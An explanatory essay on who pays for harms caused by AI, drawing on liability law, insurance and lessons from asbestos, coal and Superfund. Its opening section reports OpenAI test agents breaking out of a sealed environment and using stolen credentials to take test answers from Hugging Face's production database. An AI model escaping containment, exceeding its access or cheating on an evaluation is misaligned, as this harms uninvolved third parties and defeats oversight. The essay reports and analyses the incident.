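# Who pays for AI harms: lessons from past technologies on limited liability, compulsory insurance and liability caps

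## Who pays when a technology harms outsiders

When a technology injures someone, a court can make the injurer pay damages, or an insurer can pay on the injurer's behalf out of premiums from many firms. The victim or the taxpayer bears whatever neither of them pays. Liability law divides losses among these parties, and it comes under most strain when the victim is a third party, meaning someone who has no contract with the maker or user of the technology. Examples are a farmer downwind of a reactor and a fisherman on an oiled coast, who bought nothing and did not agree to the risk. Economists call their losses an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on outsiders and that the actor does not pay. Nuclear power, shipping and aviation all went through long disputes over such costs. For AI developers, the dispute became concrete in July 2026.

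### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over a weekend that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. According to OpenAI (2026), the test measured how well its models could hack with their usual refusals turned down. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment, but they found an unknown flaw in the only software connecting it to the outside and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and used stolen credentials to help take them from its production database. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

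Hugging Face had worked with OpenAI before, but it had no part in this test and no warning of it. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could not say whose model had attacked it; OpenAI came forward five days later. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. Even so, the clean-up fell to Hugging Face, whose staff closed the holes, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, worked through a log of more than 17,000 events and brought in outside forensic specialists.

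Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for two things, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He wanted the full traces of what the agents had done, for researchers to study, and $100 million worth of computing power, for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. Neither was a legal claim, and the $100 million was a contribution to future defence rather than a tally of losses. Delangue told CNN that he did not want to sue, as Novak reported in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (2026): the company was "a tiny startup with like 200 people" and did not necessarily have the legal resources, or the will. Yet this was hardly a poor victim. Five weeks later Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to ABC13 Houston's *Nvidia is buying AI startup that was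 hacked by OpenAI models* (2026). If a firm at that price hesitates to take an AI developer to court, a clinic or a school district with wrecked computers will probably hesitate more. (A wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI may, of course, have weighed as much with Delangue as the lawyers' bills.)

OpenAI investigated the incident with Hugging Face, gave Hugging Face's security team access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders, shut down the unreleased model involved, and said it would notify the owners of other services whose accounts its agents had used. Its published list of actions includes no payment. The investigation used three million hours of AI-chip time, which experts consulted for Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) valued at $4 million to $15 million, though some of that may have come out of the existing research budget. According to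 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI also stopped training for two weeks and added safeguards that increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20%, though it told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. All of this spending went on investigating the incident and preventing another, which has some public benefit but does not reimburse the victim.

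Others went to court. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a judge to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI called the suit without merit, Constantin reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two state laws, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisance, which is roughly conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also seeks civil penalties but not damages for Hugging Face, so the company could go uncompensated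 even if the state wins.

The California Attorney General argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and the two sides already disagree about who discovered the activity. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had, but according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of it days late from Hugging Face. Any judgment about whether OpenAI took enough care will depend partly on who was monitoring the agents.

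Bonta also objects to a cost that arises even when no attack succeeds. He writes that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The money a hospital spends guarding against an AI company's test is also an externality, and no victim of a particular break-in would think to claim it.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone noted that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The California case is less than three weeks old, and no ruling has been reported yet. The latest coverage, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), reports that Bonta restated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November.

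### Harm to buyers and harm to outsiders

The market can encourage a company to take care with its customers' property, even without lawsuits. If a parcel company's drivers break parcels, customers notice and either move to a rival or stay only for a lower price, so the company loses money. This pressure is weaker when customers are poorly informed, as they often are, but it still gives the company a reason to be careful.

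Now suppose the vans knock down cyclists. The person waiting for a parcel loses nothing. A rival that pays for better brakes and slower rounds has to charge more without giving its customers any benefit they notice, so it loses business. The same competition that protected the parcels therefore discourages firms from protecting cyclists.

Reputation softens this somewhat. Some customers avoid a firm that hurts strangers, and investors worry about the next lawsuit. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the break-in to affect its share price at a planned stock-market listing. But this pressure depends on publicity, and accidents that knock down one cyclist at a time mostly don't get much. The break-in did, as the first of its kind and at a company every AI developer knows.

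Liability is the more direct remedy because it makes the parcel company pay for the cyclists' losses. Courts mainly use two rules, negligence, which makes the injurer liable only if it took less than reasonable care, and strict liability, which makes it liable for the harm it caused no matter how much care it took.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a delivery round earns the company $70 before the cost of brake checks and accidents. With worn brakes, the round causes an average of $150 in injuries. A $20 brake check reduces that average to $80.

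| Rule | Does the company check the brakes? | What the company keeps | What cyclists lose without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $70 | $150 |
| Negligence | Yes, since skipping the check would make it liable for $150 | $50 | $80 |
| Strict liability | Yes, since $20 saves $70 in damages | The round would lose $30, so it stops running it | Nothing |

Negligence and strict liability both lead the company to check the brakes, so both produce what economists call the right level of care, meaning how carefully something is done. They differ in their effect on the activity level, meaning how much of it is done. Even with sound brakes, the round in the example does more harm than good, because it earns $50 after the check and causes $80 worth of injuries. A court hearing a negligence case considers the brakes but not whether the round was worth driving, so the company keeps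 driving it. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the injuries, so it has to weigh them against its earnings. The weakness of strict liability is that a cyclist who is certain of full compensation has less reason to look out for vans. Courts usually deal with this by reducing the damages awarded to careless victims.

The same distinction between care and activity applies to the Hugging Face case. Care includes watching the test and sealing its environment. Activity concerns whether to run hacking tests on models with their refusals turned down, and how many to run. Bonta's complaint focuses on care, but activity is the larger question if such tests remain dangerous even when run carefully.

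Suppose the parcel company now buys insurance against every claim, at a flat premium, instead of paying claims itself. The $20 brake check no longer saves it any money, so it may well stop checking. This drop in care when someone else will bear the loss is called moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, inspecting the vans, and charging more after an accident. How well those methods work varies a good deal from one industry to another.

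### Liability law for AI developers at the end of 2026

In the United States, who pays is mostly a matter of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which state courts have developed case by case. These courts have decided few cases about AI, and almost none of those involved harm to outsiders.

A victim who sues a developer for negligence faces three difficulties. The victim has to show what reasonable care would have been, for a kind of test that has little settled practice. The victim also has to show that the developer is legally responsible for what its agents did. Courts hold employers responsible for their employees, but they have no settled rule for software that chooses its own steps, and Forlini calls the law unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company. Finally, in many states a person who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage generally cannot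 recover it from a stranger who was merely negligent. This rule could matter a great deal for AI, because most victims of a long computer outage lose only money.

The federal computer-crime statute lets victims of hacking sue, but it focuses on intentional access. Nobody has shown that any person at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

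American law allows strict liability for defective products and for abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting with explosives is the textbook case. It is disputed whether an AI model is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies in a suit over a teenager's suicide, but the parties later agreed to settle and no appeals court ruled on the question. It is even less settled whether training or testing a powerful model counts as an abnormally dangerous activity. Public nuisance, the ground California chose, has had mixed results against manufacturers. California's courts used it to make paint companies pay for dealing with old lead paint in houses, while Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a large award against an opioid maker in 2021. Pending bills would settle some of these questions by statute.

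The European Union has partly succeeded in writing rules in advance. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove by letting courts order AI companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

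The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same day to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defect. Both buyers and bystanders can claim. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court may presume the defect or the link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

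The directive has large gaps in its coverage of harm to outsiders. Only natural persons can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, a company, even if it had been in force in July. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not property or data used only for work. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

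### Four ways a loss reaches the public

Sometimes victims bear a loss simply because they do not sue. Victims who are ready to sue can also end up unpaid, or paid by the taxpayer, in four main ways.

1. **The firm cannot pay.** The damages exceed everything the company owns. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and one that expects to be in this position has less reason to take care in the first place.
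2. **Nobody can prove the case.** The harm appears decades later, or has several possible causes, or could have come from any of a dozen makers.
3. **The law caps the claim.** A statute or treaty sets a maximum on what the injurer must pay for an accident, and any loss above it stays with the victims unless someone else steps in.
4. **The state has promised to pay.** The government has agreed, usually before any accident, to cover losses above a set amount or to take over claims altogether.

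## When the damage exceeds what the company owns

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but it can collect only what the company has. Under limited liability, which applies to nearly every modern corporation, shareholders can lose only the money they put in. This lets thousands of strangers fund a railway or a chip factory without risking their houses, and few economists would abolish it. Banks and suppliers can protect themselves by charging more or asking for security, but third parties harmed by the company have no such chance. For them, insolvency works like a liability cap, even though no legislature enacted it. Trout (2024) makes this point about AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*.

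A company that cannot pay for a disaster leaves victims unpaid and also has less incentive to prevent one. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how much weaker that incentive is. He gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a reactor that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

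### How limited assets change care

In the model, a company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h, which exceeds the company's assets, y.

Society does best when the cost of care, x, plus the expected harm, p(x)h, is as low as possible. A company under strict liability whose assets, y, are worth less than the harm tries to minimize x + p(x)y instead, because damage beyond y costs it nothing.

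Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and its probability is p(x) = 0.02e^(−x/100), where x is the amount the company spends on care, in millions of dollars. If the company spends nothing, the chance of an accident is 2%. Each additional $100 million it spends removes a little under two thirds of the remaining risk.

Spending more on care is worthwhile until an extra million prevents only one million of expected harm. At spending of x million, an extra million lowers the probability of an accident by 0.0002e^(−x/100), which prevents 20e^(−x/100) million of expected harm. That equals one million when x = 100 × ln 20, or about 300, which leaves a 0.1% chance of an accident. For a company that owns 20,000 million, the same extra million reduces its own expected loss by only 4e^(−x/100) million. The company therefore stops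 spending at x = 100 × ln 4, or about 139, which leaves a 0.5% chance of an accident.

| What the company owns | Care ($ millions) | Chance of accident | Expected harm ($ millions) | Borne by the company | Borne by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 300 | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $50 billion | 230 | 0.2% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| $20 billion | 139 | 0.5% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| $5 billion | 0 | 2% | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
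| $1 billion | 0 | 2% | 2,000 | 20 | 1,980 |

The $20 billion company spends $161 million less on care than a company five times its size, which adds $400 million to the expected harm. Both companies have an expected bill of $100 million, so nothing in the smaller company's accounts would reveal the extra harm. A company with $5 billion or less spends nothing on care, because even the first $1 million would cut its expected bill by no more than $1 million.

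The company may also take on projects that cost society more than they earn. For example, suppose a project would earn the $20 billion company $300 million before the costs of care and accidents. The company expects to spend $139 million on care and $100 million on damages, so it goes ahead for a profit of $61 million. But the expected harm is $500 million, which brings the total cost to $639 million and leaves society with a net loss of $339 million. Even with the best possible level of care, care and expected harm would total about $400 million, more than the project earns, so it should not happen.

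Shavell found that a negligence rule reduces the problem of too little care, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable. In the example, if the court requires $300 million of care, any company owning more than about $37 billion will spend that much, whereas under strict liability only a company that can pay the full $100 billion will. The $20 billion company still prefers to be negligent, because care and expected damages together cost it $239 million, less than the $300 million of required care. The advantage of negligence also depends on the court knowing that $300 million is the right figure, and for tests of AI agents, a court might well set the standard too low.

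The model leaves out reputation, regulators and managers' wish to keep their jobs, any of which might make a poor company more careful than it appears in the table. It also assumes that taking care does not use up the company's money, and this assumption drew the best-known objection to the model.

### When bankruptcy pays for safety

Shavell's assumption suits a driver whose care consists of watching the road. Corporate safety usually costs money, and Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that this can reverse the result. If an accident would bankrupt a company, it would lose all its remaining money, but victims could not take what it had already spent on safety. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, calculated that a dollar of care therefore effectively costs the company 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of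 an accident at care level x. With a 30% chance of an accident, the company gets a 30% discount on safety at its victims' expense. It may then spend more on safety than society would want, and a richer company may take less care than a poorer one.

The discount nearly disappears when disasters are rare, falling to half a cent on the dollar at an accident probability of 0.5%. Spending cash on care also leaves the company with slightly less to lose, which weakens its incentive to take care. Including both effects in the example changes the $20 billion company's spending on care by about $0.2 million, out of $139 million. Shavell's later article, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), accepts Beard's point but notes that it matters less when harm is less likely.

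Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, found that overspending can arise only with measures that make an accident less likely, not with those that merely make it smaller. A company with $20 billion is ruined by either a $100 billion accident or a $60 billion one, so it gains nothing from a safeguard that reduces the first to the second. For AI developers, these safeguards would include much of the work on containing an escaped agent, such as limiting how many computers it can reach. Beard's objection therefore offers little reassurance about catastrophes, and limited assets may discourage containment even more than prevention.

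### Why such companies do not buy insurance

Insurance could cover the gap between the company's assets (y) and the harm it causes (h), but the company has little reason to buy it. If the $20 billion company insured the whole $100 billion at a fair price, four fifths of the premium would cover damage it could otherwise leave with the victims. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average profit never buys insurance, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if it has enough assets to protect.

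The effect of a legal duty to insure on public safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. If it can, the company in the example spends $300 million on safety because doing so brings its premium down to $100 million. If the insurer cannot observe care, the fully covered company has no reason to spend anything on safety, so the chance of an accident returns to 2% and the fair premium rises to $2 billion. Victims are compensated in both cases, but accidents are twenty times as frequent in the second.

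Shavell later identified a subtler form of moral hazard that arises when the cover is too small to save the company. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million claim will lose everything with or without a $500,000 policy. After paying a $30,000 premium, that person has only $170,000 left to lose and so takes less care.

He also studied an alternative, a minimum asset requirement, under which a company may operate only if it owns a set amount. This does not make qualifying companies less careful, but it shuts out companies that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. He concluded that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm, and that compulsory insurance is better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care companies take. When insurers cannot, either rule may be better.

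### Evidence from polluting companies

If limited assets matter as much as the theory suggests, companies should try to keep dangerous work in entities that own little. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for evidence of this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They compared American industries between 1967 and 1980, when lawsuits over slow-acting industrial hazards were becoming a serious expense, and measured each industry's hazard by its workers' exposure to carcinogens. The number of small corporations had grown faster in the hazardous industries. They estimated that the wish to escape liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%.

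Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites Ringleb and Wiggins's study and Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drillers as strong evidence for the judgment-proof effect. That may slightly overstate the strength of Ringleb and Wiggins's evidence, because they counted companies, and a small company can still be careful. Hazardous industries may also have had other reasons to split into smaller companies during those years.

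Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured the harm itself in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), using a 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, about who had to clean up a contaminated chemical site in Michigan. The court held that a parent company does not owe the clean-up costs of its subsidiary's plant merely because it controls the subsidiary. The parent is liable only if it ran the plant itself or if a court agrees to disregard the separation between the two companies, which courts rarely do. Some lower courts had been more willing than others to make parents pay, so the ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere.

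Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two groups before and after the parents in one group gained protection. Emissions from that group's plants rose by 5% to 9% relative to the other's. The plants were investing less in equipment to reduce pollution and did not appear to be producing more. In the model's terms, this was a fall in care rather than a rise in activity.

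This is better evidence than a count of small companies, because both groups operated in the same years under the same environmental statutes. But an increase of 5% to 9% is far smaller than the fivefold rise in risk in the worked example. This is probably partly because the parents could still lose their investment if a subsidiary was ruined. Environmental regulators also kept policing the plants. And routine pollution differs from a rare catastrophe, where a parent has much more to gain from legal protection against victims' claims.

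### Coal companies that left their bills behind

American coal mining shows what happens when a company fails before paying what it owes. After a mine closes, the land needs restoring, and miners who breathed coal dust may need decades of payments for black lung disease. (The miners had contracts with the company, so they are not strictly third parties, but people living beside an abandoned mine are.) Congress had foreseen that operators might run out of money and required financial guarantees for both the land restoration and the black lung payments.

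A coal mine operator must insure against black lung claims or get the Department of Labor's permission to pay them itself, usually after depositing some collateral. If the operator cannot pay, the claims pass to the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which a federal tax on coal supports. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020) that Alpha Natural Resources, Patriot Coal and James River Coal, which all paid their own claims, went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. Their bankruptcies moved an estimated $865 million of claims to the fund. The three had deposited about $27 million in collateral, roughly 3% of that amount. Alpha had deposited $12 million against $494 million of claims.

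The coal tax has not covered the fund's costs, so the fund borrows from the Treasury. In 2008, Congress spent about $6.5 billion to relieve the fund's debts. The loss therefore fell first on the coal companies still paying the tax, some of which had presumably insured their own miners properly, and then on taxpayers.

Patriot's history resembles the pattern Ringleb and Wiggins had described. Peabody, then the largest American coal company, spun off Patriot in 2007 and transferred to it health-care obligations to thousands of retired miners. The miners' union accused Peabody of designing Patriot to fail, which Peabody denied. Either way, the company now responsible for the obligations had much less money to meet them.

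The guarantees for restoring mined land had a different weakness. A 1977 federal law requires a mining company to post a bond before it digs, but lets states accept a "self-bond", a promise to pay backed only by the company's own finances. That promise loses value if the company goes bankrupt, which is when the state is most likely to need it. GAO reported in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) that three of the largest coal companies had entered bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds outstanding. The companies kept operating and largely replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees, so the public avoided most of that cost. GAO still advised Congress to abolish self-bonding.

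The coal record shows that a legal duty to guarantee payment can leave 97% of a bill uncovered when the regulator sets the required guarantee too low and does not review it. The record does not prove that operators took less care of their miners' lungs because they expected to go bankrupt. Demand for coal collapsed for other reasons, and much of the disease came from dust that miners had inhaled many years earlier.

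### Which AI developers could pay

A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that the judgment-proof problem is one of three main reasons frontier AI developers spend too little on safety. But Trout notes that for companies with considerable assets, insolvency matters only in large catastrophes. Insolvency was never the obstacle in the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI could have afforded the $100 million that Delangue asked for.

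A judgment of $20 billion would be harder for a company to pay, but courts and companies have dealt with sums about that large. In 2015, BP agreed to pay the American federal and state governments close to $20 billion over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

**Large technology groups.** Alphabet, which owns Google, earned roughly $130 billion in profit in 2025, and Meta about $60 billion. A $20 billion judgment would cost Alphabet about two months of profit and Meta about four. Alphabet could pay even the $100 billion in the worked example out of less than a year's profit, although it would probably have to borrow because of its spending on data centres. Limited assets therefore do little to explain any lack of care by groups like these, unless the catastrophe is much larger than the one in the table. But under *Bestfoods*, people harmed by a subsidiary cannot count on collecting from its parent,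 so a group could reduce y by moving its riskiest work into a company that owns little.

**OpenAI and Anthropic.** OpenAI arranged a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, and Anthropic arranged one of $30 billion in February 2026. Either company could probably survive a $20 billion judgment by raising new money, if investors still believed in it after the accident. A $100 billion judgment would be much more dangerous. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, but limited liability protects them, like any other shareholders, from having to pay the company's debts.

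For these two companies, y should also be split into what the owners could lose and what the victims could collect. The owners could lose the company's whole market value, which rests mostly on profits it has yet to earn. This gives them a strong reason to take care, and Shavell notes that an injurer with future gains at stake will take more care than its present assets suggest. Victims cannot seize future profits so easily. They can claim cash, equipment and perhaps the models, whose price may have collapsed if the accident drove customers away. A bankruptcy court can give them shares in the reorganised company, but those are worth having only if the business recovers.

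Victims would also have to share the company's assets with its other creditors. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Not all of that is debt, and many of the contracts would presumably change in a bankruptcy, but suppliers could claim for broken agreements. Lenders with security over particular assets would be paid first, and most victims would rank equally with the suppliers. If $50 billion remained, and suppliers and victims each claimed $100 billion, both groups would get 25 cents on the dollar, leaving victims $75 billion short. So even a company whose owners have strong reasons to be careful could leave most of the damage from a disaster uncompensated.

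**Small and open-weight developers.** Open-weight developers publish their trained models for anyone to download and run. Many of them are small. Mistral, a French developer and one of the best funded, was valued by investors at €11.7 billion in September 2025. Hugging Face would also fall short of $20 billion, even if its owners handed over the entire $12.9 billion Nvidia agreed to pay for it. University groups and nonprofits own far less. The threat of a huge judgment makes almost no difference to these developers, which are in the bottom rows of the table. Open-weight developers also cannot withdraw a model that others have copied, so they have one less way to limit the damage after an accident.

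Liability insurance would add to all these sums, though *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) mentions recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies.

### Approving a model before it can do harm

If a developer will be unable to pay for harm afterwards, a regulator can try to act beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues compared the two approaches in a model with one AI developer, a population of households and two periods. At first, nobody knows how much the AI system will harm outsiders. The developer can release it to everyone at once, or test it on a limited number of users and decide in the second period whether to release it more widely.

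They first let the regulator charge the developer for whatever harm occurs, which is strict liability in the form of a tax. A developer with unlimited means and the same beliefs about the danger as everyone else makes the best decisions for society without further supervision. They then add limited liability by capping the charge in each period at the developer's sales revenue. The developer now ignores any damage above that cap and makes the wrong decisions about both testing and release.

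An advance charge based on the harm the regulator expects corrects the release decision in the second period but not the amount of testing in the first. Requiring testing and then deciding whether to approve or withdraw the system still produces the best outcome, because the regulator directly controls how many people use the system and does not rely on the developer's fear of having to pay.

Earlier versions of the work reached different conclusions, which is a reason for some caution. In the first, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome even when liability was limited. In the September 2024 revision, they favoured testing with approval but warned that developers might still choose the wrong level of innovation. The 2026 version endorses testing and approval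 most strongly. In all three versions, the developer ignores damage above what it can be made to pay, but how well the remedies worked changed with the assumptions.

Requiring approval before release also has an advantage over ordinary safety rules here. Shavell pointed out that safety rules, like negligence liability, can leave a company doing too much of something dangerous. A regulator who can refuse a release controls whether the company goes ahead, as well as how careful it is. But the regulator has to judge a new system's benefits and dangers reasonably well at the point when there is the least evidence about them.

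In the model, harm also depends on the number of users, so a system that nobody uses can't hurt anyone. The Hugging Face break-in, however, happened during a test. A regulator who waits for test results before deciding on release would act too late to prevent accidents of that kind. The regulator would also have to control the test conditions, or make sure in advance that somebody can pay for any harm done during the test.

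## When harm appears late or cannot be traced

A company with enough money to pay for a disaster may still never pay. Its victims may fall ill decades later, after the company has closed and its records have been lost. They may not know which company harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. A company that expects to avoid paying has less reason to be careful.

If the victims of an accident win their case with probability q, a company under strict liability chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises x + p(x)qh. In the running example, where an accident does $100 billion of harm, a q of 0.2 means that the company expects each accident to cost it $20 billion. It therefore takes the same care as a company that owns $20 billion and always loses in court.

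| What the company owns | Victims' chance of winning | Care ($ millions) | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 300 | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 20% | 139 | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | 100% | 139 | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | 20% | 0 | 2% |

In the last row, the company expects an accident to cost it only $4 billion, which is too little to justify any spending on care. This assumes that all the victims win or lose together, for instance because every case depends on the same disputed fact. If instead a fifth of the victims were certain to win, the company would owe $20 billion after every accident and would still spend $139 million on care.

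A low q weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents of any size, while a liability cap leaves the company fully responsible for accidents below the cap. Once harm exceeds the cap, any further harm costs the company nothing. With a low q, each dollar of harm still costs it 20 cents, so it gains something from making a big accident smaller.

Delay lowers q even when the law favors victims. A company with a 3% chance of closing each year has only a 40% chance of still existing after 30 years, and most of the managers who made the decisions will have retired by then.

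### Asbestos

For most of the twentieth century, manufacturers put asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists heat, into insulation, brakes and building materials. Inhaled fibres can scar the lungs and cause cancer. One of these cancers, mesothelioma, affects the lining of the lungs and usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Some executives had evidence of the danger by the 1930s. Most victims were workers whose employers had bought the asbestos, but some were relatives who had breathed dust from the workers' clothes.

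For decades asbestos makers paid very little. That changed in 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the family of Clarence Borel, who had installed several makers' insulation for more than thirty years. Nobody could say whose fibres had killed him, but the court let the jury hold the makers jointly responsible for failing to warn him. Claims then multiplied. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, counted about 730,000 claimants and more than 8,000 defendant companies through 2002. Defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion by then. Victims received about 42% of it, and most of the rest went to legal costs.

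Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits pending. It was still profitable, but it expected many more claims from people who were not yet ill. The solution its bankruptcy produced became the model for the industry, and Congress wrote a version of it into law in 1994:

1. The company files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits.
2. The court appoints someone to represent future victims, who cannot yet speak for themselves.
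3. The company puts money and shares into a trust, and at least 75% of the current claimants who vote must approve the plan.
4. The court orders all present and future victims to claim from the trust and bars them from suing the company.
5. The trust sets a value for each disease and pays a percentage of it, holding back the rest for people who fall ill later.

The Manville trust opened in 1988, paid early claims in full and had almost run out of cash within about two years. In 1995 it began paying 10% of a claim's value, and it later cut this to about 5%. At that rate, a mesothelioma claim valued at $350,000 pays less than $18,000. In 2011 GAO counted 60 asbestos trusts, and the median trust paid about 25%. These percentages overstate the shortfall somewhat, because a victim can usually claim from several trusts and sue any maker still solvent.

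The relaxed rules of proof did get money to victims, but they came too late to affect how much asbestos dust a shipyard worker breathed in 1943. By the time asbestos makers had become more likely to be held liable, many of them owed more than they could pay.

### Limits on using bankruptcy to settle mass claims

Companies outside the asbestos industry have wanted the same protection. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the preceding years. They offered up to $6 billion in return for an order ending opioid lawsuits against them, including lawsuits by victims who had not agreed to the deal. Some people who had become addicted after a Purdue prescription stood to receive as little as $3,500, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*.

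The Supreme Court rejected the deal in June 2024, by five votes to four. It held that, except in asbestos cases, where Congress has allowed it, a bankruptcy court cannot cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. In November 2025 a judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, under which victims who refuse the settlement can still sue the family.

Johnson & Johnson faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer, which it denies. In 2021 it moved the claims into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court rejected the bankruptcy in 2023 because the subsidiary could draw about $60 billion from its parent and so was not in financial distress. A second attempt failed that summer. In March 2025 a Texas judge rejected a third, which offered claimants roughly $9 billion, because the claimants'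 vote was flawed and the plan protected other parties too broadly. Johnson & Johnson went back to fighting the lawsuits.

These rulings make it harder for a wealthy parent or owner to settle every claim through someone else's bankruptcy. They don't change limited liability for ordinary shareholders. The rulings also disadvantage victims who fall ill late, because a trust reserves money for them, whereas ordinary lawsuits pay whoever wins first.

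### Superfund and the sites with nobody left to pay

Chemical waste poses similar problems, since it may leak for decades and come from dozens of companies. In 1980 Congress passed the law known as Superfund, which makes it much easier to find someone to pay. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can charge the cleanup to a site's present owner, whoever owned or ran it when the waste was dumped, the companies that sent the waste, and hauliers that chose the site. Liability is strict and retroactive, so it covers dumping that was legal at the time. The EPA can also usually collect the whole cost from one company and leave it to recover the others' shares.

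The EPA therefore need not prove whose barrel leaked, and responsible companies have carried out or paid for roughly 70% of the clean-up work. But they have fought hard over who owes what. In an early study, RAND researchers found that 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went on legal and related costs. Retroactive liability could not prevent past carelessness, but it gave companies good reason to watch where their waste went from then on.

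At many of the remaining sites, every responsible company has disappeared or has no money. Congress originally funded clean-up at these sites mostly through taxes on crude oil, chemicals and large companies' income. The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and the money built up from them had run out by late 2003. Ordinary taxpayers then supplied most of the programme's budget, usually more than $1 billion a year. Where no company could be charged, the public therefore paid for nearly all of the clean-up construction, including a 10% share from the state. The programme's funding also fell, from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, adjusted for inflation, according to GAO.

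Congress restored the chemical tax from July 2022 and the oil tax from January 2023. It also provided $3.5 billion from general funds, and the EPA used the first $1 billion to start work at 49 sites that had been waiting for money. For 2024, however, Congress cut the programme's regular appropriation from about $1.3 billion to about $540 million because it expected the taxes to fill the gap. The restored taxes moved much of the cost from the public back to industry, but did less to increase total funding.

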